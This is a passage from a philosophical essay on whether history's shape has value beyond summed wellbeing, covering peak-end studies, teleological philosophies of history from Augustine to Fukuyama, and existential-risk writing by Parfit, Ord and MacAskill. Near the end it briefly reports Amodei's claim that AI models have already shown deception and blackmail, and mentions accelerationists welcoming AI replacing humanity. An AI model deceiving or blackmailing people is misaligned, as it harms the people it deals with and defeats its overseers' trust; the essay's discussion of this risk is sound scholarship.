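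Bramble names Ben Bradley, another hedonist, as a leading defender of the additive view alongside Feldman. Bradley holds that it can be literally true that someone is having a bad day. If so, there are facts about how well each day goes, and a hedonist can add them up. The hedonist can also say that the misfortune in Velleman's example is equally bad for a person whether she learns from it or reads an encyclopedia later. If the lesson makes her feel better about the misfortune, that feeling counts, but the misfortune's being "redeemed" adds nothing more.

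Bramble thinks that only a whole life, not a day, can go well or badly for someone, in which case there are no daily values to add up. Cullity's doubt is less sweeping. Nelson Mandela was badly off in prison on Robben Island, but Cullity thinks his life was better for him because he triumphed over that hardship. Broome replies to such cases that when a long effort succeeds, the success may mean the effort was good for the person all along. Kauppinen says something similar.

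Cullity doubts the reply that later success can make earlier years better, because he finds it hard to believe that prison was good for Mandela at the time. He also suspects that the reply gets the explanation backwards, because we decide how good the whole life was and then spread that value over its years. Broome has the same worry about attempts to assign the value of a long life to particular moments. If we must know the total before we can work out the parts, adding up the parts is pointless. The reply also weakens the argument that two orders of the same events must be equally good. If later success can make earlier years better, rearranging a life may change how good its years are.

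### Peaks and endings

Psychologists have given defenders of the additive view some reason to distrust judgments about whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, participants read short biographies, including one of a woman called Jen, who was extremely happy until she died suddenly and painlessly in a car accident. She lived for either 30 or 60 years, and some versions added five years that were pleasant but less happy.

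People thought Jen's life was less desirable with the extra years, and also that it contained less happiness in total. Doubling the length of her happy life had no effect on their estimates of her total happiness. A person may reasonably think that a long life is no more desirable than a short one, but sixty extremely happy years contain more happiness than thirty.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) found the same pattern in people's judgments of their own pain. Thirty-two men held one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. They also held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds and then another 30, while the experimenters warmed the water to 15°C, which still hurt. When the men had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

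The same paper describes an earlier study by Fredrickson and Kahneman, in which people watched short films of things like penguins at play or an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. People's ratings afterwards depended mostly on a weighted average of their strongest feeling and their feeling at the end, and the length made no separate difference. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found that this peak-end effect was large and robust, and stronger than the effect of an upward or downward trend.

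The peak-end rule averages a history's highest and last scores, which gives Improvement 8 and Decline 5. People who judged this way would strongly prefer Improvement even if they cared nothing about progress. But the rule is a poor guide to value, because it gives 8 to histories scored 8, 8, 8 and 8, 2, 8, and the terrible middle period should count against the second.

*Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* found that events after a person's death changed how people rated the quality of the life and even its happiness. Kauppinen thinks that a success after someone's death can make her life better, but it can't have made her happier while she was alive.

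These studies show that people make mistakes when they add up happiness over time, but they don't show that value is a sum, just as widespread mistakes about probability don't show which bets are worth taking. The participants may also have been right to care about endings, even if they were wrong about total happiness. The peak-end rule can't explain every preference that supports narrative value. Hana, whose bakery succeeded, and Leo, who won the lottery, have the same peak and the same ending. So do the person who learned from her misfortune and the one who read the encyclopedia. The psychology therefore weakens the location and pattern accounts more than the narrative account.

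### People who don't see their lives as stories

In *Against Narrativity*, Strawson (2004) argues that two claims are false. The psychological claim is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story. The ethical claim is that experiencing your life this way is good, and essential to living well.

Strawson distinguishes two kinds of people. Diachronic people feel that the self they now experience was there in the past and will be there in the future, while Episodic people don't. An Episodic woman knows that she went to a certain school and will grow old, but she doesn't feel that her present self was at that school or will be there in old age. According to Hauskeller (2016), Strawson thinks both kinds of people are normal and can flourish equally. He says "there are good ways to live that are deeply non-Narrative". He also thinks the ethical claim does harm, because it needlessly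 distresses people who don't fit it and can be highly destructive in psychotherapy.

Some of Strawson's critics partly agree with him. Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, agrees that people have overstated how far the self is a narrative, and easily recognizes himself in Strawson's description of an Episodic person. Lukić (2024) grants that a few people may not need a narrative self, but argues that Strawson's view is not a real alternative for everyone else.

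A defender of narrative value doesn't have to refute Strawson, since on Kauppinen's account a life story can have value even if nobody tells it. An Episodic carpenter may have spent years learning to make violins, and the violins she now makes show that those years were well spent. Strawson gives us a reason not to tell her that she ought to see her life as a quest, but he doesn't show that her apprenticeship added nothing to her life.

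His examples would help the additive view more if he showed that people without a narrative outlook could live equally good lives whether or not their efforts led to anything, but he doesn't. Connie Rosati, in *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), separates the claim that relations among the parts of a life affect its value from the further claim that these relations are narrative. Someone who doubts the second claim can still accept the first, and if the first is true, the additive view is false.

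### History without narrative value

On the additive view, the only reason to regret that history declined instead of improving is that people might have avoided the hardship altogether. Early events still matter a great deal because they affect what comes later. A government that wrecks the soil does harm in every century in which people go hungry as a result. But once we have counted the harm in those centuries, the decline itself adds no further loss.

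The additive view also implies that adding a disappointing final period can make history better. Suppose that after the final 8 in Improvement, AI systems keep humanity comfortable for another long period. People achieve little and fare only moderately well, so the period scores 3. Many of us might think this a poor way for human history to end, much as the participants thought that Jen's life was worse with five mildly pleasant years at the end. But the extra period raises the total from 15 to 18, so on the additive view it would be a mistake to give it up for a better ending.

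## Philosophies of history with a goal, and why they lost support

Masny's two histories have set endings. From late antiquity to the nineteenth century, many European thinkers believed that real history did too, and that they knew roughly how it would end. According to a teleological philosophy of history (from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal"), history as a whole moves towards a goal that explains and justifies its course. If such a theory were true, a famine or a war could have a place in the plot of history, much as a misfortune has a place in the life of someone who learns from it. The main theories differ on who directs this plot, whose story it is and how it ends.

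### Augustine and providence

When the Goths sacked Rome in 410, many pagans blamed the Christians, who had abandoned the old gods. Augustine answered them in *The City of God* with an account of all of history. In his account history happens only once, whereas many ancient philosophers had thought that time ran in cycles. Its ages match the days of the week in which God made the world. The first runs from Adam to the Flood, the second from the Flood to Abraham, and the next three, of fourteen generations each, from Abraham to the birth of Christ. We live in the sixth, and nobody can work out how long it will last. In the seventh the saints will rest in God, and their rest will lead into an eighth day that never ends.

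Augustine thought that God directs this plot, since a God who took such care over a bird's feather would not have left human kingdoms outside his providence. But Augustine points out that God does not give power only to the good. God raised up Nero as well as Augustus, and Julian, who turned against Christianity, as well as the Christian Constantine. He thought God's reasons were just but mostly hidden from people, so a historian could not work out the ending by studying the rise and fall of empires. Augustine believed he knew it only because scripture revealed it.

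Augustine sees history as the story of two communities, or cities, one of people who live by human standards and the other of people who live by God's. He holds that the second will reign with God forever and the first will suffer eternal punishment. In his view, God foresaw who would be wicked and made use of them, so that history gains beauty from contrasts, as a poem does. But the condemned have no share in that beauty. A history could therefore be well composed as a whole and dreadful for many of the people in it.

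In Augustine's view, the saved get little credit for their happy ending, since even their good works are really God's. On Kauppinen's account of merited success, this ending might therefore add little narrative value to their lives. Augustine would not have seen this as a problem, because he thought that people who claimed their good works as their own misunderstood where those works came from.

### Kant's guiding thread

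According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History*, Enlightenment thinkers rejected the religious interpretation of history but kept the idea that it has a goal, which they saw as a better and more perfect civilization. Kant tried to explain how history could have such a goal when people had never agreed to pursue one, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784).

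He admitted that human history looks like a mixture of folly, vanity and malice. But he found some encouragement in statistics. People decide for themselves whether to marry, yet yearly marriage tables in large countries are regular. He thought the history of the species might also have a regular course that no individual intends.

His argument for a goal starts from the claim that nature intends every capacity of a creature to develop fully, because a useless organ would make no sense. Human beings have the capacity to reason, which develops only through trial, practice and teaching. A single life is too short for it to develop fully, so this must happen over many generations, each passing on what it has learned.

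For this, people need a just society that leaves them free to compete with one another. No state can perfect its own laws while it has to arm itself against its neighbors, so states also need a league with common laws. People are driven towards both by their "unsocial sociability". They want company, but they also want their own way, and their vanity and greed push them into efforts they would otherwise avoid. Kant compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while a tree on its own grows crooked. War has a similar effect on states, which will form a league only after suffering devastation, although they could have seen the need for one from the start by using reason.

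In Kant's philosophy of history, nature, which he also calls Providence, directs a story about the human species that ends with peace under law, where all human capacities can develop. People carry out this plan without knowing it.

The claim about useless organs is the weakest part of the argument. Since Darwin, biologists have been able to explain how organs develop without supposing that nature intends anything, and why some cave fish still have the remains of eyes that cannot see. If capacities can go to waste, we cannot infer that reason will develop from the fact that it needs many generations to do so. Kant also asks whether it is reasonable to find purpose in every part of nature and deny it to the whole. It can be, just as every tool in a shed has a purpose though the pile of tools may have none.

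He did not claim to have proved that the plan exists. He conceded that a history written with such a goal in mind might seem like a romance, and he thought nature had so far revealed very little of the path. He offered the idea as a "guiding thread" for putting events in order and did not want it to replace the work of ordinary historians. He also thought it could do some good, because people who believe a better condition is possible may help to bring it about. Understood in this way, the theory is partly a hope, so evidence that would refute a prediction does less to undermine it.

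### What people must do for themselves

Kant argues in his third thesis that nature wanted human beings to produce for themselves everything that goes beyond their animal existence, and to have no happiness or perfection except what they create by their own reason. His evidence is that nature gave them little besides reason and free will. Bulls have horns and lions have claws, but people have only their hands. Their food, shelter, safety, amusements, knowledge and even goodness of heart must therefore be their own work. It is as if nature cared less about their well-being than about their having only themselves to thank for it.

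Kant was willing to accept much unhappiness for this. He imagines people living as shepherds in perfect harmony, contented and fond of one another, but with all their talents undeveloped. Suppose their history scores 6 in each of three periods, a total of 18, against 15 for Improvement. Kant would still choose Improvement, the more troubled history, because he thinks the shepherds' lives would be worth hardly more than their sheep's. A defender of the additive view could reach the same verdict by counting developed talents as a good and giving the shepherds lower scores. But a shepherd who cares more about peace than talent could reasonably question those scores.

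Kant's thesis requires people to do the work of history, but not to plan it. The people in the town where AI systems make the discoveries do not meet this standard, because their own reasoning contributed nothing to the vaccine they hear about one evening. Someone might reply that human reason produced the AI systems, and so, indirectly, the vaccine. Kant does not say whether that would count, since he had no reason to imagine a tool that does the reasoning itself.

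Kant was also uneasy that, on his theory, earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. They lay the foundations of a building that only the last generation will have the good fortune to live in. He calls this strange and puzzling, but he thinks it is unavoidable if reason is to develop fully in a species whose members die while the species lives on. In a footnote he wonders whether the inhabitants of other planets might each fulfill their purpose in a single lifetime.

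His answer explains why the arrangement might be necessary but doesn't make it fair. If Ana, Ben and Clara live in that order, Ana does the hardest work and scores 2, while Clara moves into the finished building and scores 8. As with the family on the hillside, humanity can take credit for Clara's happiness only if we treat the three as one agent. Velleman's idea of redemption does not clearly help Ana, because in his example the person who learns the lesson is the one who suffered the misfortune.

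The grandmother who wanted olives is in a better position than Ana, because the harvest was her own goal. But Kant says the early generations worked for the later ones without intending to, and people who never had the goal cannot easily share in its success.

### Hegel and Marx

Hegel, who lectured on world history in Berlin in the 1820s, made freedom the goal of history. As Kuukkanen describes it in *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, Hegel thought that people in the ancient "Oriental" world recognized only the ruler as free, that the Greeks and Romans recognized some people as free, and that modern Europeans were coming to recognize that everyone is. The story is about what Hegel calls spirit, roughly the shared mind of humanity as it appears in the laws, religion, art and thought of different peoples. It ends when spirit understands that it is free and lives under institutions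 that make its freedom real.

Hegel thought reason directs history through people who are pursuing other aims. Napoleon may have wanted glory, but to Hegel his conquests mattered because they helped create the modern rational state. Hegel called happy periods the blank pages of history. He thought of India and China as static, which left a large part of humanity out of the story.

Kant hoped that knowing history's goal would help people reach it. Hegel thought that philosophers understand an age only when it is nearly over. As he put it, the owl of Minerva flies only at dusk. He could therefore claim to find a pattern in the past without predicting the future. But he needed some reason to think his own age was nearly over, since a philosopher in the middle of the story may mistake that point for the end.

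Marx also thought that history develops through conflict, but he traced the conflict to how people make their living. New tools and methods allow people to produce more, until the existing rules about property and labor get in the way. A law that ties peasants to a lord's land may suit a farming economy, but it keeps factory owners from hiring the workers they need. The class that gains from the new methods then struggles against the class that gains from the old rules, and eventually the rules change. Marx thought that feudalism had given way to capitalism in roughly this way, and that capitalism would give way to a classless society.

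In Marx's account, nobody directs history from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that people make their own history, "but not in circumstances of their own choosing". One class after another takes the leading part, until the industrial workers free everyone by freeing themselves. In 1859 Marx wrote that the prehistory of human society would end with capitalism. People would then, for the first time, direct their common life instead of being subject to an economy that none of them controlled. AI could reverse this change if people learned to govern their common affairs and then handed them over to it.

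### Progress as a religious idea

The German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the modern belief in progress is a secular form of Christian belief. Marx is his best example. In Marx's theory, as Löwith reads him, the workers take the place of the chosen people, the revolution that of the last judgment, and the classless society that of the kingdom of God.

Löwith's charge is serious because philosophers who borrowed Christianity's account of how history ends may no longer have a reason to believe it. Augustine believed it because he thought God had told him. Someone who gives up revelation but keeps the ending needs another reason, and may not have noticed that the original one is gone.

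The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, finds the 1964 reply by another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, more enlightening. Blumenberg argued that belief in progress grew because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. The longer the world lasted, the more people could see that they were learning and inventing things by their own efforts. This modest idea of progress owed little to the last judgment. But Christianity had also taught people to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole was for. When they lost confidence in the Christian answer, they used the idea of progress to answer the question instead, and ended up with theories that claimed far more than anyone's experience of learning and inventing could support.

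Neither view supports Hegel or Marx. Löwith thinks their accounts of history are disguised theology, and Blumenberg thinks they answer a question that nobody needed to ask. But if Blumenberg is right, someone can believe that medicine has progressed since 1800 without believing in a hidden plan. And even if Löwith is right about where the belief in progress came from, that doesn't show that the belief is false, any more than astronomy's large debt to astrology shows that astronomy is false.

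### Popper on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) criticizes the view that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its future course. His main argument has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.

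The second step rests on the idea that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. Someone in 1600 who predicted Newton's theory of gravity in full would already have had the theory.

This does not rule out every prediction. A doctor might reasonably expect better treatments for cancer in thirty years without knowing what they will be, and Popper accepted that some kinds of social prediction are possible. But even the general direction of history, which a defender might say is all Marx predicted, depends on what people invent. Marx expected industry to bring workers together in ever larger numbers until they were strong enough to take power, but new machines could just as well replace workers or scatter them.

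Popper also objected on political grounds, and Kuukkanen connects this objection with Popper's criticism of Plato, Hegel and Marx. If rulers believe that history must lead to a perfect society, they can treat their opponents as obstacles to progress and feel justified in silencing them. This is a good reason to fear people who are certain where history is heading, but it does not show that their theory is false. The objection also applies less to Kant, who was not certain.

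### Danto on stories that are not over

Arthur Danto, an American philosopher, argued that we cannot know the full significance of an event while later events are still to come. His example is the sentence "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618." It is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618, because nobody knew the war would last thirty years.

In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), Danto imagines a perfect witness who knows everything the moment it happens, including what everyone is thinking, and writes it all down at once. The record would be complete in one sense, but while it could include the birth of a baby in Lincolnshire in 1642, it could not describe this as the birth of the man who would explain the motion of the planets. To describe an event as part of a story, we need to know what came after it. Velleman thinks the same is true of a misfortune in someone's life.

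Danto thought that philosophers such as Hegel and Marx gave events a place in the story of history before they could know how the rest of it would go. This objection applies even to people who make no predictions. Hegel could describe the Greeks' place in the history of freedom only by assuming that nothing after his own time would change it. Augustine avoids the problem because he claims to know the ending from God, who can see all of time at once, but people who don't believe him have no way to check.

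### Grand narratives and the catastrophes

Jean-François Lyotard's *The Postmodern Condition* (1979) describes a loss of faith in what he called grand narratives or metanarratives, the large stories people use to justify institutions such as universities, states and political parties. In one, humanity gradually frees itself, and scientists deserve support because their knowledge helps it do so. In another, which comes from German philosophers of Hegel's time, the separate branches of knowledge gradually join into one system. Lyotard defined the postmodern attitude as "incredulity toward metanarratives".

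In later essays, Lyotard gave specific reasons for no longer believing these big stories about history. Hegel had written that what is real is rational, and Lyotard answered that Auschwitz was real and not rational. Marxists said that the workers and the Communist movement had the same interests, but workers rose against Communist governments in East Berlin in 1953 and in Budapest in 1956. These examples give stronger reasons to doubt the stories than the general mood Lyotard described, since loss of belief is not a refutation. Critics have also said that a story in which humanity outgrows its big stories is another big story.

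The catastrophes of the twentieth century were a problem for anyone who expected steady improvement. Theodor Adorno wrote in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) that no universal history leads from savagery to humanity, though one does lead from the slingshot to the megaton bomb. But neither Kant nor Hegel expected steady improvement. Kant predicted devastation and thought states would learn from it to live in peace. He might have pointed out that governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations during the Second.

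The harder question is whether anything could justify such events. A teleological theory is supposed to explain why the bad periods were worth having, and Kant hoped that his would be a "justification of Nature". It would be grotesque to tell someone whose family died in Auschwitz that the murders helped bring about the United Nations, even if that were true. The United Nations might be very good, but the dead gain nothing from it. Kant's puzzle about the early generations was already a version of this problem, although he was thinking of people who had worked hard, not people who had been murdered.

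Historians objected more simply that the evidence did not fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the last three thousand years give little support to one fixed process of development. Societies have taken many paths, and which path a society took often depended on accidents.

### Fukuyama's end of history

Philosophers in the English-speaking world had mostly abandoned these theories when Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, revived one. He published an essay in 1989, a few months before the Berlin Wall fell, and the book *The End of History and the Last Man* in 1992. He claimed that people had run out of serious alternatives to liberal democracy, so the long argument about how to organize a society was coming to an end, though he expected wars and elections to continue.

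Kuukkanen explains that two desires drive Fukuyama's plot. People want prosperity, and this leads societies towards markets and modern industry. But a country can become rich without becoming democratic, so the desire for prosperity alone does not explain why the story ends in liberal democracy. People also want others to recognize their dignity, and Fukuyama thought that only liberal democracy could give this recognition to everyone. He took the idea from Hegel and from the philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who had given influential lectures on Hegel in Paris.

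Jacques Derrida replied to Fukuyama in *Specters of Marx* (1993) that violence, inequality and famine had never affected so many people. He meant absolute numbers, which can rise with the population even when the share of people who suffer is falling. Later events challenged Fukuyama more directly. Kuukkanen points out that the United States and its allies failed to build stable democracies in Iraq and especially in Afghanistan, China became more powerful without becoming democratic, and populists gained support in countries that Fukuyama had thought were near the end of history.

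A defender can call these events setbacks. But anyone who calls every failure a setback should say what kind of failure would count against the theory and how long it would have to last. Otherwise, nothing could show that the theory is false.

Fukuyama believed that history was moving towards peace and plenty, but he was not sure that this made a good ending. He wrote in 1989 that the end of history would be "a very sad time", because people would no longer risk their lives for great causes and would spend their time solving technical problems and satisfying consumers. The "last man" in the title of his 1992 book comes from Nietzsche, and is a comfortable person who no longer wants anything difficult.

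### A better shape without a guarantee

All these critics attack the claim that history has a plot with a known or guaranteed ending. Someone can prefer Improvement to Decline without accepting that claim. Even if you don't know whether a sick friend will recover, you can think it would be better if she did.

If Popper is right, we cannot know which of the two histories we are in, but we can still compare them. Danto's argument has the same limit. He shows that people in the middle of a history cannot give a final account of what its events mean, but they can still make conditional judgments. We can say now that this century's scientific work will have a better place in history if later generations use its findings well than if a war destroys them. Löwith's argument is about where the idea of progress came from, but we can put the permutation test to people who have never heard of the last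 judgment.

Lyotard's worry is harder to set aside, because people who rank whole histories have to decide which changes count as improvements, and the powerful have often decided this in their own favor. Hegel's treatment of India and China is an example. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, accepts this criticism and says believers in cultural progress must give up the ideas that it passes through fixed stages, that providence or natural forces guarantee it, and that Europe leads the way for everyone else. Knutzen thinks a cautious belief in progress is still reasonable without these ideas, because people have made real gains in health, knowledge and justice and may well make more, although they could also lose them.

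Without a guaranteed goal, we also lose the justification it gave for past suffering. Even if human history turns out to be like Improvement, and Improvement is better than Decline, it would not follow that the suffering in the first period was acceptable, or that anyone was right to cause it. A woman may be glad of what she learned from a serious illness and still be right to wish she had never had it. Similarly, a historian can say that a war led to better laws without saying that those laws made it worth fighting.

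Some recent writers have returned to thinking about history as a whole in this more limited way. Kuukkanen describes the work of Zoltán Boldizsár Simon and others, who believe climate change and AI could bring changes so great that the past is a poor guide to them. They try to map possible futures rather than find a law that predicts which one will happen.

### Superintelligence and the end of history

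Some people now expect AI to bring history to a climax. Moynihan compares debates about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with much older religious debates. Some participants, often called accelerationists, want AI to develop as fast as possible, and a few say they would welcome AI replacing humanity. Others fear that outcome and want to slow development or impose controls. But both sides expect a threshold, perhaps quite soon, beyond which little recognizably human may remain.

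Moynihan finds a similar division among Christians. Many believed that history was the perfecting of mind or spirit, and that its completion would end human life as we know it. (The Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is closely related to *telos*.) In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against reaching the limit of perfection too quickly. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval movement, tried to reach it sooner by rejecting moral rules, which they thought did not bind a divine being.

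Fears about what a superintelligence might do also have a precedent. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God actually does, which respects morality and the laws of nature, from everything that God could do. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between an AI aligned with human interests and an unaligned one. He also thinks that some people who worry about AI safety have a religious kind of hope that an aligned superintelligence will answer every question and end disagreement, much as earlier Christians expected a thousand years of happiness on earth.

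He does not conclude that the danger is imaginary. Every idea has precursors, and people who mock others' religious habits usually have some of their own. Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous depends on what it could do and what it would aim at, and theologians' past worries about God's power don't answer either question.

He adds that human extinction is very different from the apocalypse, in which good finally triumphs over evil. After extinction, the universe would go on without anyone in it who cared about either. People who fear extinction are therefore not just repeating a religious story, because extinction lacks the triumph that made the story consoling.

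Moynihan sees the resemblance as a reason to think carefully about the risk. He suspects he made this kind of mistake himself in the conclusion of his 2020 book on the history of the idea of human extinction, where he wrote about the triumph of intellect over nature. His argument most weakens claims that have little other support. Researchers can test what an AI system can do, but nobody has tested whether a superintelligence would end disagreement. If people believe it would mainly because they have inherited a wish for history to end well, they should be much less confident about it.

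Moynihan himself thinks that history has no final state, because reasoning beings will keep finding and correcting mistakes in their values for as long as they exist. He would not want an aligned AI to make our present values permanent, and he hopes for a world that is "survivable rather than solved". He may be too confident that the process must continue, since a government with powerful AI systems might be able to stop people from revising their values for a very long time. Moynihan also wants the process to continue, for a reason close to Kant's third thesis. He thinks that values are really ours only if we have earned them by our own effort and revised them willingly. Kant made a similar demand, but he thought this work was leading to a goal that nature had chosen.

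## Humanity's story in writing on existential risk and the far future

Philosophers who thought history was moving towards a goal seldom worried that it might stop before getting there. After 1945 many people did. The American journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a large nuclear war might leave no survivors. He wrote, "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth," and treated the end of all future births as a separate loss from the deaths of everyone alive.

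An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. People who write about such risks often describe history as a story that has barely begun, with humanity as a child or a teenager. Some do so only to show how long the future could be. Others argue that humanity is immature and should therefore be careful with its power. In a few passages, the writer seems to treat the story itself as valuable, so that ending it early would be bad for reasons beyond the loss of future lives. Only these passages contain a claim about narrative value, but a single writer may make all three points within a page.

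### How old is humanity?

Parfit ends *Reasons and Persons* by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between the first two. He thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If this possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. His comparison is accurate, since five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.4 seconds of a day.

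The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses a human life instead of a day. Mammalian species typically survive for about a million years, and he takes *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. If a million years is an 80-year life, then:

age of humanity = 80 × (200,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 16

Many researchers now estimate that our species is about 300,000 years old, the figure Knutzen uses, partly because of Moroccan fossils dated in 2017. The same calculation then gives 24. Ord allows in Edge's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't* that our past may be a little longer than 200,000 years, and that perhaps we should also count some of our other hominid ancestors. The answer depends far more on the number we choose for the whole span.

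| Years so far | Whole span | Age on an 80-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 million years (a typical mammal) | 16 years |
| 300,000 | 1 million years | 24 years |
| 200,000 | 2 million years (roughly *Homo erectus*) | 8 years |
| 200,000 | 1 billion years (while the Earth is habitable) | 6 days |
| 200,000 | 1 trillion years (while some stars still burn) | 8 minutes |

Ord uses more than one of these spans. He calls humanity sixteen in his first chapter, but in his introduction, where he has trillions of years in mind, he puts it in its "earliest infancy". William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, gets a different age in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by counting the years people live instead of calendar years. People have lived about four trillion years in total so far. If humanity lasted another million years with a tenth of today's population, people would live about 800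 trillion more, and humanity would now be five months old.

Giving humanity an age on this scale means guessing how long it will last. To know that humanity is sixteen, we would have to know that it will last a million years, which anyone who worries about extinction doubts. If we died out next year, humanity would be close to eighty now. This is not a problem when Ord or Parfit only wants to convey how much might lie ahead. But nobody can argue from humanity's youth that it will last a long time.

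Species may not have a normal life course. The biologist Leigh Van Valen argued in 1973 that, within a group of related organisms, a lineage's chance of dying out does not depend on its age. Later studies have found exceptions. But if he was right about mammals, a species with an average span of a million years can expect another million whether it is new or very old. A person of sixteen, by contrast, can expect more years than a person of seventy.

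### Power without maturity

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea of a technological adolescence, a period in which a civilization can destroy itself and has not yet learned to control its power. He thought a radio message from another civilization would be encouraging even before anyone decoded it, because the senders must have survived this period. Ord opens his first chapter with a passage in which Sagan imagines many planets reaching this "time of perils", where some civilizations set limits on what they do and pass through safely, and others perish.

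Ord says that humanity at sixteen is just coming into its power and is "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". On his scale, each year of life stands for 12,500 years, so farming began less than ten months ago, the Industrial Revolution about a week ago and the nuclear age a little over two days ago. Humanity did not grow into this power the way a teenager does, and the bomb would have been just as dangerous if people had invented it when humanity was eight or twenty-four.

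Ord's better evidence comes from particular events. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had been out of radio contact, the crew did not know whether war had begun, and men were fainting in the heat. Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, the agreement of the captain and political officer would have been enough to launch it. But Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla, happened to be on this one, and he refused. People had built weapons whose use could depend on where one officer was stationed, which is alarming whatever humanity's age.

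Comparing humanity to a teenager may even make the danger look smaller. Most teenagers survive. They have parents, learn from accidents, and tend to become more careful as they get older. Ord thinks humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and he says we cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error because they allow no second chances. We also do not know how often civilizations grow out of this stage, since we know of only one and it is still in that stage.

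In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's idea to AI in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei believes that we are entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and he doubts that our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning about civilization-level damage.

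UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* illustrates Amodei's metaphor of adolescence with a teenager who has the keys to a supercar. The blog Tax Research UK describes adolescence as the phase in which strength arrives before judgment, and points out that society lags behind while the technology develops quickly. Both readings are reasonable, but neither would give an unworried reader a reason to worry. Amodei's own reasons are claims about AI. He expects systems that could work like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he says AI models have already shown deception and blackmail. His argument depends on whether he is right about what such systems will be able to do, and the comparison with adolescence doesn't strengthen it.

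The word "inevitable" is different, because it affects what people think they can do. Unlike a teenager, who cannot decide not to grow up, a government or company can decide not to build something, although it may fear that others will build it first. Whether powerful AI is inevitable therefore depends on whether companies and countries can agree to limits and check that others keep them. Amodei calls the belief that doom is certain false and self-fulfilling, and he thinks the odds are good if people act carefully.

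### Whether the story itself adds value

Ord seems to appeal to narrative value when he writes that extinction would leave most of the book of human history unwritten, with "the narrative broken off", but he doesn't rely on it. He is mainly concerned about what the lost future could contain. He lists beauty, understanding, freedom, adventure and art, and says that whichever of these a reader values, their descendants could take it much further.

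The additive view already explains why this loss would be bad. If Improvement (2, 5, 8) stopped after its second period, its total would be 7 instead of 15. By MacAskill's numbers, if humanity lasts a million years at its present size, about eighty trillion people are still to come, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth eighty million lives on average. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue from the size of the future and our ability to affect it, and their reasoning doesn't depend on history having value as a story. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a defense of these views against the critic Émile Torres, adds that the argument still works if humanity never leaves the Earth.

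But the argument assumes, as Knutzen explains, that the world is better for having more happy people in it. Many philosophers reject that premise. Someone who thinks that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse needs another reason to regret extinction, and narrative value could be one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett took this position in 1978, saying it would be a shame if such an exciting story stopped with long-term endeavors incomplete.

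Parfit offered both kinds of reason. He thought that people who care about total happiness would regret the happiness that extinction prevented, and that others would regret the loss of further progress in the sciences, the arts and the movement towards a just world community. He had particular hopes for moral philosophy. Because large numbers of people had only recently begun to study ethics without religion, he thought the subject was at an early stage and nobody could yet say whether its students would come to agree as mathematicians do. The subject's youth is important to this argument because slow progress means much less in a new subject than in one that has had two thousand years of serious work, where it would look hopeless.

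Thinking of history as a story may also hide the question of whether the future would be good, because readers who like a story will be inclined to want it to continue before asking what happens next. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for reducing extinction risk depends largely on how good humanity's survival would be. If the first two periods of a history scored 2 and 5, and the third was so full of misery that it scored −8, then on the additive view it would be better for the history to end after the second period, with a total of 7 instead of −1.

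Comparing extinction with the death of a sixteen-year-old can mislead in another way. A girl who dies at sixteen loses the years she would have had, but if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they lose nothing. Schell saw this difficulty and thought the loss was hard to describe because nobody would be left to suffer it. Unless humanity itself can suffer a loss, the comparison makes extinction look like a tragedy with a victim.

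### What the living owe to the dead

Sagan thought that extinction would also take away some of the significance of our ancestors' lives, because they had contributed to their descendants' future. Ord develops this idea into an argument about duty. If we let humanity end, he says, we would fail to achieve what our ancestors dreamed of, betray their trust, and end the practice in which each generation repays the last by working for the next. He draws on Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and people not yet born.

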